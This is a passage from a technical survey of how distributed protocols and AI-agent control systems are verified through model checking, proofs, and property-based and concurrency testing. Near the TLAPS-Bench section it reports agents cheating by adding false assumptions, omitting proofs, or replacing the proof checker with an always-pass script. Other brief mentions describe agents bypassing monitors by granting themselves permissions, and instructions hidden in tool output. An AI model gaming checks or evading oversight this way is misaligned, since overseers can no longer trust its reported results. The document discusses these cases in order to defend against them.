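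Oetsch and colleagues also proved that no general procedure can decide whether passing every test within a given scope guarantees that a program is correct, even for a very restricted class of logic programs. Such a procedure could be used to decide whether any two of these programs always give the same answers, which is known to be impossible. It may still be possible to prove that a given scope is sufficient for a particular program, but the small-scope hypothesis is not such a proof, because it is a generalization about typical errors.

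Both experiments tested programs on inputs, and the faults were small and artificial, so the results apply only loosely to protocols whose errors depend on the order of events. Yu and colleagues provide some direct evidence for protocols. They report that TLC could exhaustively check one description of a processor's memory rules only for two processors with at most one request each, but still found an error. A designer can increase the scope until the check is too large for the computer to finish, and look for a reason why a larger system would add no new kind of interaction. The designer needs a proof to turn that reason into a guarantee for any number of requests.

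### Amazon's experience

The best-known industrial evidence comes from Amazon Web Services, whose engineers began using TLA+ in 2011. Newcombe, Rath and colleagues (2015) report that the engineers had applied it to ten large systems, including DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centers.

Rath, who designed DynamoDB's methods for copying data and recovering from faults, had tested them extensively on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages. The team had run long stress tests on real hardware. Rath had also found several bugs in early versions by writing detailed informal proofs. He then spent a couple of weeks writing a TLA+ description, and the team ran TLC on a cluster of ten machines. TLC found that the database could lose data if a particular sequence of failures and recoveries interleaved with other processing, a bug that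 design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed. The shortest counterexample had 35 steps.

A system with few machines and few requests can still have a run of 35 steps, and a breadth-first search has no fixed limit on the length of a run. A bounded symbolic check of 34 steps would have missed this bug. So would a simulation that tried only short combinations of faults, unless it happened to start in an unusual state.

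Another team knew its algorithm had a subtle bug, which had appeared only after months of testing. An engineer spent two weeks learning TLA+ and describing the algorithm in it, and TLC then found the bug in seconds. When the engineer added a repair that the team had already designed and reviewed to the model, TLC found a different run that led to the same problem. A second, stronger repair passed the check.

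Newcombe and colleagues list bugs in five of six components they describe in detail. In the sixth, part of a lock manager, the check increased the team's confidence but missed a bug that could stop the system from making progress. The engineers had asked TLC to check only safety, and a model checker that checks every reachable state within the model's finite scope still tests only the properties someone has written down.

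This account comes from engineers who had chosen the method and were encouraging colleagues to adopt it, and it has no comparison group of teams that spent the same weeks on more testing. Rath's belief that more conventional work would not have found the 35-step bug is an expert's judgement. The bugs are still good evidence that careful testing can miss serious design errors. The engineers also say they do not know whether the running code matches the checked design, a problem that conformance checking addresses.

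A decade later, Brooker and Desai write in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that many Amazon engineers found TLA+ hard to learn because it looks more like mathematics than programming. Amazon has developed P since 2019, partly for these engineers. P models a system as communicating state machines, which resemble the services they already build. Teams working on storage, databases and computing have used it.

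Their main example is S3, Amazon's storage service. S3 used to offer only eventual consistency, so a program could save a new version of a file, read it back immediately and get the old version. In 2020 Amazon announced strong consistency, under which a read that follows a completed write returns the new data. The change required difficult alterations to the index S3 uses to find stored objects. Describing the new protocol in P helped the team remove several design bugs early and check some risky optimizations before adopting them.

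Brooker and Desai give no scope or number of states for the S3 check, so it is hard to judge how much of the protocol's behavior it covered. Model checking can also show which precautions are unnecessary, as well as which are missing. Brooker and Desai report that engineers who modeled the Aurora database's commit protocol in P and TLA+ found a way to cut the communication from two network round trips to one and a half without weakening any safety property.

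### Recent checks of agent systems

Developers of software for AI agents have also begun to report model-checking results, usually from much smaller formal models. The scope of the check is often more informative than the headline number.

Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, proposes a standard record for the claims that AI agents make, so that an auditor can later repeat the check behind each claim. The invariants require, for example, that no claim is both suppressed and shown to a user, and that every claim a user sees has entries in the audit trail for its emission, verification and disclosure. TLC found no violations in 38,563 states.

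That total covers three formal models, with 2,345, 4,601 and 31,617 states. Each was checked separately, so an error that needs features from two of them could appear in neither. The scope was two claims and an audit trail of at most six entries, which is just enough for both claims to go through emission, verification and disclosure. Kadaboina used symmetry reduction, so each counted state may stand for several equivalent ones.

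A larger run with three claims reached more than 166 million states without a violation before it ran out of computing power. Because the search was breadth-first, this is good evidence that shorter executions don't violate the invariant, but some states were left unexplored, so longer executions still could. The unsafe budget protocol also shows no violation in its first 95 states. Kadaboina leaves a proof for systems of any size to later work.

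*Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that restricts an AI model's output to actions the current policy permits. Its main example is a medical agent that must stop recommending a dose as soon as the rules change. The formal model has three possible actions (a safe dose, an unsafe dose and a referral to a human) and a limit of five on the policy's version number. TLC found 324 distinct states, none more than eight steps deep, and no way for a forbidden action to be permitted.

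Sharma cites the small-scope hypothesis in support of this result, but also lists what the formal model excludes: simultaneous actions by several agents, realistic conflicts between policy updates, and unlimited sequences of policy versions. Only the last exclusion concerns size, so the hypothesis gives some reason to expect that five versions will reveal the errors that fifty would. There is no such reason to expect a model with one agent to reveal errors that arise between two, because the model omits the events that cause them. Elsewhere, the paper includes "concurrent agent actions" among the interleavings that TLC covered, which is hard to reconcile with the first exclusion.

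Sérié (2026) is more careful in *OxyMake*, which describes a tool that decides which steps of a data-processing job need to run again. People, scripts and AI agents can all operate the tool. Sérié calls the result "a claim about *bounded model checking*, not proof" and gives the bounds for each of three formal models. The largest is used to check that two sessions never hold the same job at once, and has 1,663,056 states with three sessions competing for two jobs.

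Sérié also lists the check's assumptions, one of which is that the database saves each change either completely or not at all. This is true on a local disk but can fail on the network file systems that computing clusters use, and the guarantee no longer applies there. OxyMake contains the checked protocol for claiming jobs but does not yet use it to decide which session runs a job, so two sessions can still do the same work.

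Sérié then planted a fault in each of two formal models. One removed the check on which session holds a job, and the other let an undeclared input affect the identity of a stored result. TLC found a violation in both cases. This rules out the possibility that those invariants passed only because nothing in the formal model could make them false.

### The AI model as a free choice

None of these formal models contains a language model. Nobody can reduce a trained network's behavior to a short list of rules, so designers usually replace the network with a free choice among all the actions that the surrounding software permits in each state. The checker follows every one of them. The budget example does this by letting payment requests reach the controller in any order and at any time. In Sharma's formal model, the choice is among the three medical actions.

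As with any rule that code enforces, the result then holds for every AI model that acts through the same interface, even one that tries to overspend. Whether the model can recognise a test doesn't matter, because the checker has already tried every permitted action.

Model checking does not estimate how likely a counterexample is to occur. A counterexample may depend on a series of choices that today's AI models would almost never make. That is rarely a good reason to ignore a violation of a safety invariant, because AI models change often and many people try to manipulate them. But some counterexamples come from mistakes in the formal model, so Zheng and Zhang, who checked five agent protocols, keep a separate category for violations that result from their own unsupported assumptions. They also distinguish the steps that a protocol prescribes from accidents, such as an expired credential,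 and from attacks, such as instructions hidden in a tool's output, so readers can see whether a counterexample requires an attacker.

Free choice covers only the actions in the formal model, as the designer described them. An agent that pays two fraudulent invoices has respected a budget of two payments. In Sharma's medical example, a dose can be within the permitted range and still harm a patient who is taking another drug. Sharma says the system would carry out such an action and give it "a clean compliance record". Catching the harmful dose would require an invariant that mentions the patient's other drugs and a formal model that includes them. It is not clear that anyone could write an invariant for a rule such as "do not mislead the customer".

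The other omission is any effect that bypasses the modelled interface. The budget example assumes that money leaves only when a controller's request goes through. If the agent can also run commands on a computer that stores the company's card details, it can pay without the controller. The simulated evacuation agent could similarly get around its monitor by granting itself permissions. A model checker would have found this only if the formal model included the permission-granting tool.

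Connections between systems create such routes even when each system passes its own check. Zheng and Zhang built five formal models in which a bridge passes messages between agent protocols. Of 21 invariants about the combined systems, 20 failed, and checking the protocols separately could not have revealed any of these failures. In one, an operation that requires the user's consent under the first protocol goes through a second protocol that has no consent step. The formal models had only two or three agents and two capabilities, but their small size does not invalidate the counterexamples.

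A designer who knows about a route can easily add it to the model. If the formal model of the safe budget protocol also allows a step in which the agent pays directly from the company's card without asking for a unit, the checker will report a violation after three steps, all of them direct payments.

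## Proof: any number of processes and any order of events

The model checker covered the safe protocol for three payment requests and a budget of two. A real operator might have thousands of requests and a budget of 500, and nobody can check every possible pair of numbers separately. A proof can cover every pair with one finite argument.

A rule holds under arbitrary distributed concurrency if it holds for every number of processes and requests, every interleaving of their steps, runs of every length, and every fault that the stated assumptions allow. The assumptions are necessary because no protocol can stay within its budget if, for example, the payment service pays out money that nobody requested. For the safe protocol, the main assumptions are that each request takes effect at most once and that the controller reserves a unit and sends the request in a single step.

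### Why no algorithm can decide every case

No program can decide, for every protocol, whether the protocol's invariant holds for every number of processes. Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved this in *Limits for Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems* (1986), and the result holds even if the system has finitely many states at each size.

We can see why by spreading the memory of an arbitrary computer program over n processes, one cell each. Together, the processes run the program for as long as it fits into n cells. The invariant is that the program has not finished. For any given n, a model checker can decide whether the invariant holds by trying every state. But it holds for every n only if the program never finishes, however much memory it has, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for all programs.

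This result rules out a method that works for every protocol, but a particular protocol can still be proved correct. For some families of protocols, a cutoff theorem makes this easier by showing that if the invariant holds up to a certain size, it holds at every larger size too. *Reasoning about Rings* (E. Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi, 1995) proves a well-known cutoff theorem for identical processes in a ring that pass around a token carrying no data. Checking a ring of four is enough to show that no two of these processes are ever in a restricted part of their code at the same time.

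The budget example also has a cutoff. Suppose a run with a budget of 2 and a thousand requests ends with three payments. We can delete every step of the other 997 requests. Each of those requests at most took a unit and, under the unsafe protocol, perhaps gave it back, so without them the controller never has fewer units than before, and every remaining step is still possible. This leaves a run with three requests and three payments, which a check of three requests would have found. The safe protocol passed that check, so it never exceeds a budget of 2, however many requests there are.

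The same argument gives a cutoff of B + 1 requests for a budget of B, but each budget would still need a new check.

### An inductive invariant for the budget

An inductive invariant is a condition that is true at the start and that every allowed step preserves. If it also implies the safety invariant, then the safety invariant holds in every reachable state. The proof considers each kind of step once rather than whole runs, so it covers every interleaving, however long.

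Let B be the budget, *available* the number of available units, *sent* the number of sent requests that can still land, and *landed* the number of payments. The safety invariant is *landed* ≤ B. The obvious first attempt at a proof is to show that every step preserves it.

That attempt fails in a state where the budget is 2, two payments have landed and a third request is on its way. The condition is true there because landed is 2, but it becomes false if the third request lands. The safe protocol never reaches this state, but the proof can't use that fact yet, because the condition is the only thing we may assume about the state before a step.

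A second attempt might be that sent + landed is at most B, which excludes the troublesome state. Now consider one landed payment, one request on its way and one available unit. The condition is true again, but the controller may use the available unit to send another request, which brings the total to three. The condition has to include the available units as well:

available + sent + landed = B, and available is never negative.

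| Step | Available | Sent | Landed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | B | 0 | 0 | B |
| Send, allowed only if available is at least 1 | −1 | +1 | no change | no change |
| Refuse a request | no change | no change | no change | no change |
| Land | no change | −1 | +1 | no change |
| Time out, safe protocol | no change | no change | no change | no change |
| Time out, unsafe protocol | +1 | no change | no change | +1 |

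Under the safe protocol, every step leaves the total at B. Only a send lowers the number of available units, and it requires at least one, so that number never falls below zero. The number of sent requests can't be negative either, so landed is at most B. The argument doesn't depend on the value of B or the number of requests.

With a budget of 2 and three requests, the condition holds in exactly the 19 states that the model checker reached. Inductive invariants usually also allow some unreachable states. These are harmless as long as no step leads from one of them to a state where the condition is false.

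The proof fails for the unsafe protocol at the last row of the table. In the seven-step run that overspends, the total is 2 until the timeout at step 2 raises it to 3, where it stays. The proof therefore fails at the mistake itself, five steps before any money is lost. If request 1 no longer counts as sent once it has timed out, the timeout leaves the total at 2, but the proof then fails at step 7, because the late landing adds a payment without removing a sent request. No other way of counting can make the proof work, because the protocol does overspend.

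The table also relies on each assumption. If the network duplicates a request and both copies take effect, the second landing raises the total to B + 1. If the controller sends a request before it records the reservation, a crash between the two steps leaves the total too high. If it records the reservation first, the designer can repair the proof by adding a fourth count, for units reserved for requests not yet sent. Reserving moves a unit into this count, and sending the request moves it out. A crash in between leaves the unit there, so the total is still B.

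### Turning scenarios into a proof

Even this small protocol took two failed attempts, and real protocols have many more variables and kinds of step. *Scenario Proofs for Verification of Distributed Protocols* (Ang, Pîrlea and Mathur, 2026) argues that the search is hard because it forces designers to think about states that can't occur, such as the one where two payments have landed and a third is on its way. Designers usually explain a protocol by walking through typical runs, and Ang and colleagues turn such walkthroughs into proofs. Their scenario is a pattern that describes many representative runs, while a simulated scenario is a single run.

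The designer has to prove three things about the pattern:

- **Sound reordering.** The designer lists pairs of neighboring steps that may change places. Whenever the original order is possible, the new order must also be possible and must lead to the same state.
- **Coverage.** It must be possible to turn every run of the protocol into one that fits the pattern, using only the listed swaps.
- **Correctness.** Every run that fits the pattern must end in a state where the invariant is true. Checking the final state is enough, because if a longer run passes through a bad state, the part up to that state is a run too.

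For the safe budget protocol, a suitable pattern is "some sends, followed by some landings". Timeouts change nothing, so the pattern can leave them out. The only swap needed is from "land 1, send 2" to "send 2, land 1". This swap is sound because a landing doesn't change the number of available units, so the controller could have sent request 2 before request 1 landed.

To prove coverage, we add one step to a run that fits the pattern. If the step is a landing, the run still fits. If it is a send, moving it left past all the landings makes the run fit again. Every run is built from the empty run one step at a time, so this covers all runs. For correctness, each send uses up a unit and nothing gives one back, so there are at most B sends, and there can't be more landings than sends.

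The unsafe protocol doesn't fit this pattern. If no units are left, the controller may be able to send request 3 only because request 1 has timed out, so "time out 1, send 3" can't become "send 3, time out 1". The opposite swap is sound, since an earlier refund never prevents a send. The pattern therefore has to allow sends after timeouts. But then B no longer limits the number of sends, and the correctness proof fails.

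The designer's three original scenarios fall short on coverage, because none of them contains a third landing in any order.

Ang and colleagues apply their method to six protocols, including one in which computers in a ring elect a leader. Each computer sends its own number to its neighbor, which passes on numbers larger than its own and discards smaller ones. A computer that gets its own number back becomes the leader. The journeys of different numbers don't affect one another, so the pattern can follow each one from start to finish before beginning the next. Only the largest number gets all the way round, so there is at most one leader. An inductive invariant for the same protocol has to include the less obvious fact that a number in transit is larger than those of all the computers it has already passed.

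The hardest of the six is Paxos, a protocol by which several computers agree on one value even though competing rounds of proposals overlap. The pattern completes the rounds one at a time, in numerical order, and moves all ignored messages to the end. The correctness proof therefore doesn't need to cover overlapping rounds, whereas the usual invariant has to describe which values an earlier round might still choose.

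The designer still has to find a suitable order, which Ang and colleagues consider perhaps the hardest and most creative part, and loops in the pattern need their own invariants. No tool checks these proofs yet. The coverage proof doesn't use the invariant, so a designer who later adds a second safety rule can reuse that proof and only has to prove correctness again.

### How well machines find proofs

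A proof checker can confirm that every step of a finished proof is valid. TLAPS, the checker for TLA+ descriptions, splits a proof into small claims and passes them to automatic provers. Finding the inductive invariant is usually harder than checking it, and can take an expert weeks or months.

Cao, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to automate this step in *Synthesizing Inductive Invariants for Distributed Protocols via IC3 and Large Language Models*. One of their examples is two-phase commit, in which several computers must either all commit a transaction or all abort it. An abort also requires that a flag be set to record that some computer has voted no or failed. As in the budget example, the safety rule is not inductive. It allows a state in which a computer has received the order to abort but the flag is not set, and the next step from that state can break the rule. The protocol never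 reaches this state, but the invariant still has to exclude it.

The team first asked the language model Claude Opus 4.6 for a complete invariant and reported each failed check to it. The model ran out of time after 44 attempts. Each attempt combined 13 to 26 conditions, many of them correct, but the model kept including some that were too strong, and the failed checks didn't show which ones. For example, it often included the condition that an order to abort goes out only if some computer has not voted yes. That is false because a computer can vote yes and then crash.

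The team's tool, IC3Syn, gives the model smaller tasks. It looks for a state one step away from a violation, then works backwards through the states that could lead to it. When it finds a state that nothing leads to, it prompts the model for a condition that rules that state out. Model checkers test each suggestion before IC3Syn adds it to the invariant. For two-phase commit, this took 171 seconds and two requests to the model.

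IC3Syn found invariants for all 29 protocols in the study. With the same time limits, Claude Opus 4.6 alone found them for 23. IC3Syn still solved 27 when it used a weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash, instead of Opus. These included one version of two-phase commit that Opus had failed to solve alone. The backward search therefore helped a lot on the harder protocols.

IC3Syn tests its invariants only on small systems, so Cao and colleagues used TLAPS to prove that all 29 invariants are inductive for systems of any size. AI agents wrote most of these proofs. The longest, for a protocol that changes which servers hold copies of a MongoDB database, has over 3,000 lines, none of which a person wrote directly.

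Most of the 29 protocols are small textbook models. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) collects 265 properties from 95 TLA+ descriptions of protocols and software, many of them in industrial use, and tests agents on 70 of the harder ones. The agent receives a description and a property, and must deliver either a complete proof, including any invariants it needs, or a counterexample.

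The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31 of the 70 properties (44.3%) in at least one of three attempts, and GPT-6 Astra proved 30. The three rounds with GPT-6.1 Sol cost $329 in total. The team tested only OpenAI models and did not include GPT-6.2 Astra, so other current models may do better.

Success depended heavily on the system. Both leading models proved all 15 properties of FLASH, a protocol that keeps processors' copies of memory consistent. For etcd, a database that many distributed programs use for coordination, GPT-6.1 Sol proved that there are never two leaders in the same term but failed to prove that committed entries survive. No model solved the benchmark's problem about Wildfire, another memory protocol.

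Most failed attempts ended with an incomplete proof, often because the agent had not found a strong enough invariant. In another 537 attempts, the agent gave the entire property to an automatic prover without breaking it into manageable parts. GPT-6 Astra did something similar with a database transaction protocol. It found a promising strategy and proved the supporting facts, but repeatedly submitted the rest of the argument as a single claim, which the prover could not handle.

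GPT-6 Astra did better with ZooKeeper, another coordination service. GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model, wrote about 13,000 lines on where messages came from and where they went, without proving either of two properties about leaders. GPT-6 Astra proved both after treating recorded votes and certain messages still in transit alike, as support for a leader. The budget proof similarly adds together payments that have landed and requests still in transit.

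If a proof attempt fails, the property may be false, or it may be true but hard to prove. While preparing the benchmark, Cheng and colleagues found 46 problems in the descriptions. In a description of MongoDB's transactions, for instance, an agent found that one transaction could use two routers that read the data as of different times. Earlier model checking had missed this because it included only one router.

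Some agents also tried to cheat. One added a false assumption, from which any property follows. Another relied on a supporting claim whose proof it had left out, and a third replaced the proof checker with a script that always reported success. The benchmark prevents these tricks by locking the original description and property, checking every supporting claim, and running the final check on a clean copy of the software. Anyone who receives a proof from an AI agent should take the same precautions.

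### Proofs about real software

Two of the proofs that Brooker and Desai report from Amazon concern security boundaries. Cedar is a language for rules about who may do what, such as which employees may read a file. Amazon wrote an implementation in Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proofs, and proved that it has several security properties. Customers use a separate version written in Rust, and the team checks that both versions give the same outputs for the same inputs. The evidence that the proved properties also hold for the Rust version therefore comes from testing.

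Firecracker runs customers' software in virtual machines. That software communicates with the host computer through simulated devices, such as a network card, which an attacker might try to use to break out of the virtual machine. Amazon's engineers used Kani, a tool that reasons about Rust code, to prove that key properties of the boundary between the virtual machine and the host hold whatever the customer's software does.

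*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) addresses the order of events across several machines, which neither of these proofs covers. It considers AI agents and starts with a shared budget of $100,000. One agent is trying to spend $45,000 and another $60,000. The budget covers either purchase alone, but if the agents act without information about each other, they may spend $105,000 in total.

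In Sterling's design, Agentic Redux, agents can only propose changes. A central program called the meta-agent works out what state a proposal would lead to, checks every invariant in that state, and makes the change only if all of them hold. Sterling proves that if the invariants hold at the start, they hold in every reachable state, whatever the language models reply and in whatever order the meta-agent considers the proposals. The argument goes step by step, as in the budget proof, but the designer doesn't have to find an inductive invariant because the meta-agent rejects any change that would break an invariant.

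This guarantee covers only the state the meta-agent has recorded. Suppose the only invariant is that at most two payments have landed, and an agent proposes to refund the unit for a timed-out request. The refund doesn't change the number of recorded payments, so the meta-agent allows it. When the third payment lands, the meta-agent can refuse to record it, but the money has already been paid. The condition on available + sent + landed would have blocked the refund. Designers who use Agentic Redux may therefore still need an inductive invariant for actions with effects outside the system.

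A human supervisor in Agentic Redux may also approve a change that breaks an invariant, in which case the guarantee no longer applies. A language model wrote about 90% of the appendix containing the formal proofs. Sterling corrected errors in earlier versions and considers the final proofs sound, but this review is weaker evidence than a proof checker would give.

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a system that decides whether an AI agent may make each tool call, and relies on a proof checker for much of its argument. The system's core is written in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker, so the team could prove facts about the same functions that run in the finished system. In their main example, an agent may email the public parts of a report to one person, once. Agenra uses up the permission before it calls the email tool and never gives it back,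 even if the tool reports a failure. The safe budget protocol follows the same rule. The team proves that use of a limited permission never exceeds its quota, even counting attempts whose outcome is unknown.

Not every application makes this choice. Shivakumar and colleagues also studied Dyad, an open-source app builder that gives users a limited number of free messages. If a message fails, Dyad returns it to the user's allowance, so the result for Dyad covers only messages that succeed.

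Rules can also change after someone has proved something about them. Suppose one permission allows an agent to delete file B once, and the next allows it to delete file A once. An administrator then extends the first permission to cover either file. The agent can now delete A twice, using both permissions. But Agenra always uses the first permission that fits, so if the agent deletes A once and then tries to delete B, Agenra refuses the second deletion, which it allowed before the change.

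Shivakumar and colleagues built a checker that tests whether a change preserves everything agents could do before. It approved all 21 changes in their collection that met this condition and none of the 30 that didn't. Safety requires a separate check, because raising the email limit from one to two also meets the condition.

Each of these proofs depends on assumptions about the software's environment, and bugs in verified systems have often been found there. Brooker and Desai's article does not list any assumptions about networks, storage or clocks for the two Amazon proofs.

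| Proof | Network | Storage | Clocks | Interfaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe budget protocol | Requests may be late, lost or reordered, but each lands at most once | Reserving a unit and sending a request are one step | None, since a timeout may come at any time | Money leaves only through the controller's requests |
| Cedar | Not given | Not given | Not given | The Rust version gives the same answers as the Dafny version |
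| Firecracker | Not given | Not given | Not given | The customer's software may do anything at the device boundary |
| Agentic Redux | The meta-agent handles one proposal at a time | The state and the log change together | Times come from outside and may be wrong | Only the meta-agent changes the state, and other software records outside events correctly |
| Agenra | The system handles one call at a time, and a call may fail with its outcome unknown | Nobody can tamper with or reset the records during a task | Quotas do not renew over time | Every relevant call goes through Agenra, its Python code passes on exactly the approved call, and tools do only what they declare |

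Agentic Redux and Agenra both make concurrency manageable by sending everything through a single gate, one item at a time. The agents may run on any number of machines, but the gate must put their requests into a single order. If an operator runs two copies of the gate so that one can take over if the other fails, the copies must agree on that order. Protocols such as Paxos can provide this agreement, but the operator then also needs a proof for the protocol and for the takeover.

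## Property-based and adversarial testing: searching the running code for a violation

The budget proof covers a description of the safe protocol, not the code that operators run. A programmer who writes the controller from that description can still make a mistake, such as leaving an old refund in the timeout handler. Property-based testing runs the program on many generated inputs and looks for one that breaks a stated rule. Any violation it finds happened in the code itself, but unlike a proof, the testing doesn't cover every case.

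### Properties, generators and oracles

Property-based testing became popular with QuickCheck, a tool for the programming language Haskell (Claessen and Hughes, 2000). The programmer writes a property, a statement that should be true for every valid input, such as that reversing a list twice gives back the original list. A generator produces random inputs, and an oracle decides whether each run was correct, usually by evaluating the property. QuickCheck runs 100 tests by default. Claessen and Hughes also test a false property, that reversing two joined lists is the same as reversing each one and joining the results in the same order. The first test disproves it with the lists [2] and [−2, 1].

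A weak oracle lets wrong programs pass. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test that checks only whether a sorting function's output is in order. A function that drops some elements and sorts the rest would pass this test. For the same reason, an oracle for the budget rule has to count landed payments, not just available units.

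The generator matters as much. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into a sorted list, with the property that the result is still sorted. QuickCheck generated random lists and discarded the unsorted ones. Short lists are much more likely to be in order by chance, so in one batch of 100 tests, 49 used an empty list and 32 used a list with a single element. A function that fails on every longer list would have passed all 81. These tests were close to vacuous passes, in which a check succeeds only because it never exercises the condition under test. Claessen and Hughes solved the problem with a generator that produces only sorted lists.

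When a test fails, much of the random input usually has nothing to do with the failure. Most property-based testing tools therefore shrink the input. They remove or simplify one part, run the test again, and keep the change if the test still fails. They repeat this until no simplification they try preserves the failure. The result is usually small enough for a person to understand, though it isn't always the smallest possible failing input.

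### Sequences of steps

The budget rule depends on a history of events, so testing it takes more than one input. In stateful property-based testing, the generator produces a sequence of commands, and the test applies them to the program one at a time, checking the invariant after each. For the budget controller, the tester replaces the real payment service with a simulated one, so that landings and timeouts become commands too. Three requests give nine commands, since each request can be sent, land or time out.

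A generator that picked seven of these commands blindly would almost never find the overspend. Of the 9^7 (about 4.8 million) sequences of seven commands, only 288, or about 1 in 16,600, are possible runs of the unsafe protocol that end with three payments. Most of the others contain an impossible step, such as landing a request that the controller has not sent.

Suppose instead that the generator picks each step uniformly at random from those possible at that moment, until none is left. A sent request is then equally likely to land first or time out first. As with the earlier random runs, the invariant holds only if neither of the first two requests times out, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%. The other 75% of complete runs end with three payments.

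The length of the runs also matters. The third payment always comes at the end of a run, at step 7, 8 or 9, depending on how many requests time out. If the tester limited runs to six steps, the search would never find the violation. With a limit of seven steps, 25% of runs would expose it, and with a limit of eight, 62.5% would.

One failing run might look like this: send 2, time out 2, send 1, send 3, time out 3, land 3, time out 1, land 1, land 2. A shrinking tool can delete "time out 3" and then "time out 1", and the run still overspends. If it then deletes "time out 2", the controller refuses request 3 and the run passes, so the tool puts that step back. The seven remaining steps show that the mistake is in the refund for request 2.

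### Search rates and failure rates

Real requests rarely time out as often as half of the time. At the earlier rate of 1 timeout in 1,000, the unsafe protocol overspends in about 0.2% of runs, so a tester using that rate would need 500 runs on average to see one violation. The uniform search needs 1.33 runs on average. Ten uniform runs would all miss the fault about once in a million attempts, whereas 1,000 runs at the realistic rate would all miss it 13.5% of the time.

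The search finds the fault faster because it makes timeouts common, so the 75% doesn't estimate how often the system will fail in use. It would stay at 75% however often real requests time out. Comparing faults by these rates can also be misleading, since a fault that shows up in most of the search's runs may be rarer in practice than one that shows up in few. Estimating a failure rate requires sampling from realistic conditions, as in the simulations with measured timeout rates, but that is usually a poor way to find faults.

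### Deterministic simulation

A tester can't easily make a real network deliver a particular message after a different one has timed out. Deterministic simulation makes this possible by running the whole distributed system in a single thread, inside a simulator. Brooker and Desai describe its wide use at Amazon. The simulator controls every source of randomness, including thread scheduling, timing and the order in which messages arrive. Developers can specify an order to test, such as one that caused a bug before. They can also let the simulator pick orders at random or, if there are few enough, try them all.

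If the simulator makes all its random choices from one starting number, or seed, the same seed replays the same run exactly. A programmer can then repeat at will a failure that would appear once a month in a data center. Simulated time can also pass much faster than real time, so a request can arrive an hour late in a test that takes milliseconds.

For the budget controller, the simulator could deliver request 1 after its timeout, duplicate a message, or crash the controller between recording a reservation and sending the request. It can produce only the kinds of event its developers built in, but they don't have to foresee which combinations are harmful.

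### A guaranteed chance of finding a race

Choosing every step at random works well for the budget example because the runs are short. It can work very badly when a bug appears only if one thread runs for a long time before another does anything. A thread is one of several sequences of instructions that a program runs concurrently. If thread A must take 12 steps before thread B takes its first, a scheduler that picks A or B with equal probability at each step reaches the bug in 1 run out of 4,096 on average.

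Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues (2010), in *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, solve this by making far fewer random choices. Their method, probabilistic concurrency testing, works as follows for a program with n threads and at most k steps:

1. Give the threads a random order of priority.
2. Pick d − 1 of the k steps at random as change points.
3. Always run the highest-priority thread that isn't waiting for something. When the run reaches a change point, move the current thread below all the threads that still have their original priority.

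The number d is the depth of the bug, which is the smallest number of ordering constraints that are enough to trigger it. "A's twelfth step comes before B's first" is one constraint, so that bug has depth 1, and with two threads the method finds it in half of all runs. For any bug of depth d, each run finds it with probability of at least

1 / (n × k^(d−1)).

In the earlier race, two copies of the budget controller share one remaining unit. Adding a third thread that keeps a log gives n = 3. Each copy must read the count before the other subtracts the unit, which gives two ordering constraints, so d = 2. With k = 100, the bound is 1 / (3 × 100), or 1 in 300.

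One run shows where the two factors come from. Suppose copy B starts with the lowest priority, which has probability 1/3. Copy A then reads the count before B does anything. If the change point falls just before A subtracts the unit, which has probability 1/100, A drops to the lowest priority. B reads the same count, takes the unit and sends its request, and A later takes the unit and sends its request too. The real chance is higher than 1 in 300 because the copies can also swap roles.

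About 900 runs are enough for a 95% chance of finding such a bug, even in the worst case, although a program with three threads and 100 steps has up to about 3^100, or 5 × 10^47, interleavings. The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. For d = 3, the guaranteed chance per run falls to 1 in 30,000, so reaching the same 95% takes about 90,000 runs. The guarantee also applies to only one fixed set of inputs, so trying more schedules won't find a bug that needs different inputs.

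In practice, the method often does much better than its bound. Burckhardt and colleagues compared it with stress testing, which runs a program repeatedly under heavy load. A million stress runs never triggered a known bug in PBZIP2, a multithreaded file compressor. Probabilistic concurrency testing triggered it in 70% of runs, against a guarantee of about 0.01%. It triggered a bug in a queue shared by several threads in only 0.2% of runs, against a guarantee of 0.03%, while stress testing again found nothing.

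Later work has changed the ranking of these methods more than once. *Fray* (2025) cites one comparison in which probabilistic concurrency testing beat several others, with simple random scheduling second, and another in which the newer partial-order sampling beat probabilistic concurrency testing. *Concurrency Testing in the Linux Kernel via eBPF* (2025) reports that random methods tend to do better than systematic ones on large programs.

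For a small program, a tool can replace the random choices with a complete search. Loom, a checker for Rust programs, reruns the same test with a different interleaving each time until it has covered them all, skipping some that can't make a difference. Like TLC, it gives a definite answer within its scope, but it runs the program's own code, so nobody has to write a separate formal model. The answer still applies only to the commands and data in that test, and the number of interleavings soon becomes too large to cover. Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues (2021) report in *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node in Amazon S3* that even a fairly small test of Amazon's storage software takes tens of thousands of indivisible steps. They used Loom for small, critical pieces of code and Shuttle, a tool that picks interleavings at random, for everything larger.

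### Amazon's ShardStore

Bornholt and colleagues tested ShardStore, the software that keeps customers' data on the disks behind S3. It had about 44,000 lines of Rust and changed constantly, which made a full proof impractical. The team instead wrote a reference model of each main component, a much simpler program that should return the same results. These models came to 450 lines in total. The one for ShardStore's index, for instance, is an ordinary lookup table in memory, while the index itself is a complicated structure spread across a disk.

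The tests generate random sequences of operations, such as storing data, reading it, cleaning up unused space and restarting. They apply each operation to both ShardStore and the reference model, and compare the results. A crash operation restarts the software and discards some of what was in memory. ShardStore may then lose recent data, but not data it had already reported as safely stored. Another operation makes a disk access fail, after which a read may return nothing but must never return the wrong data.

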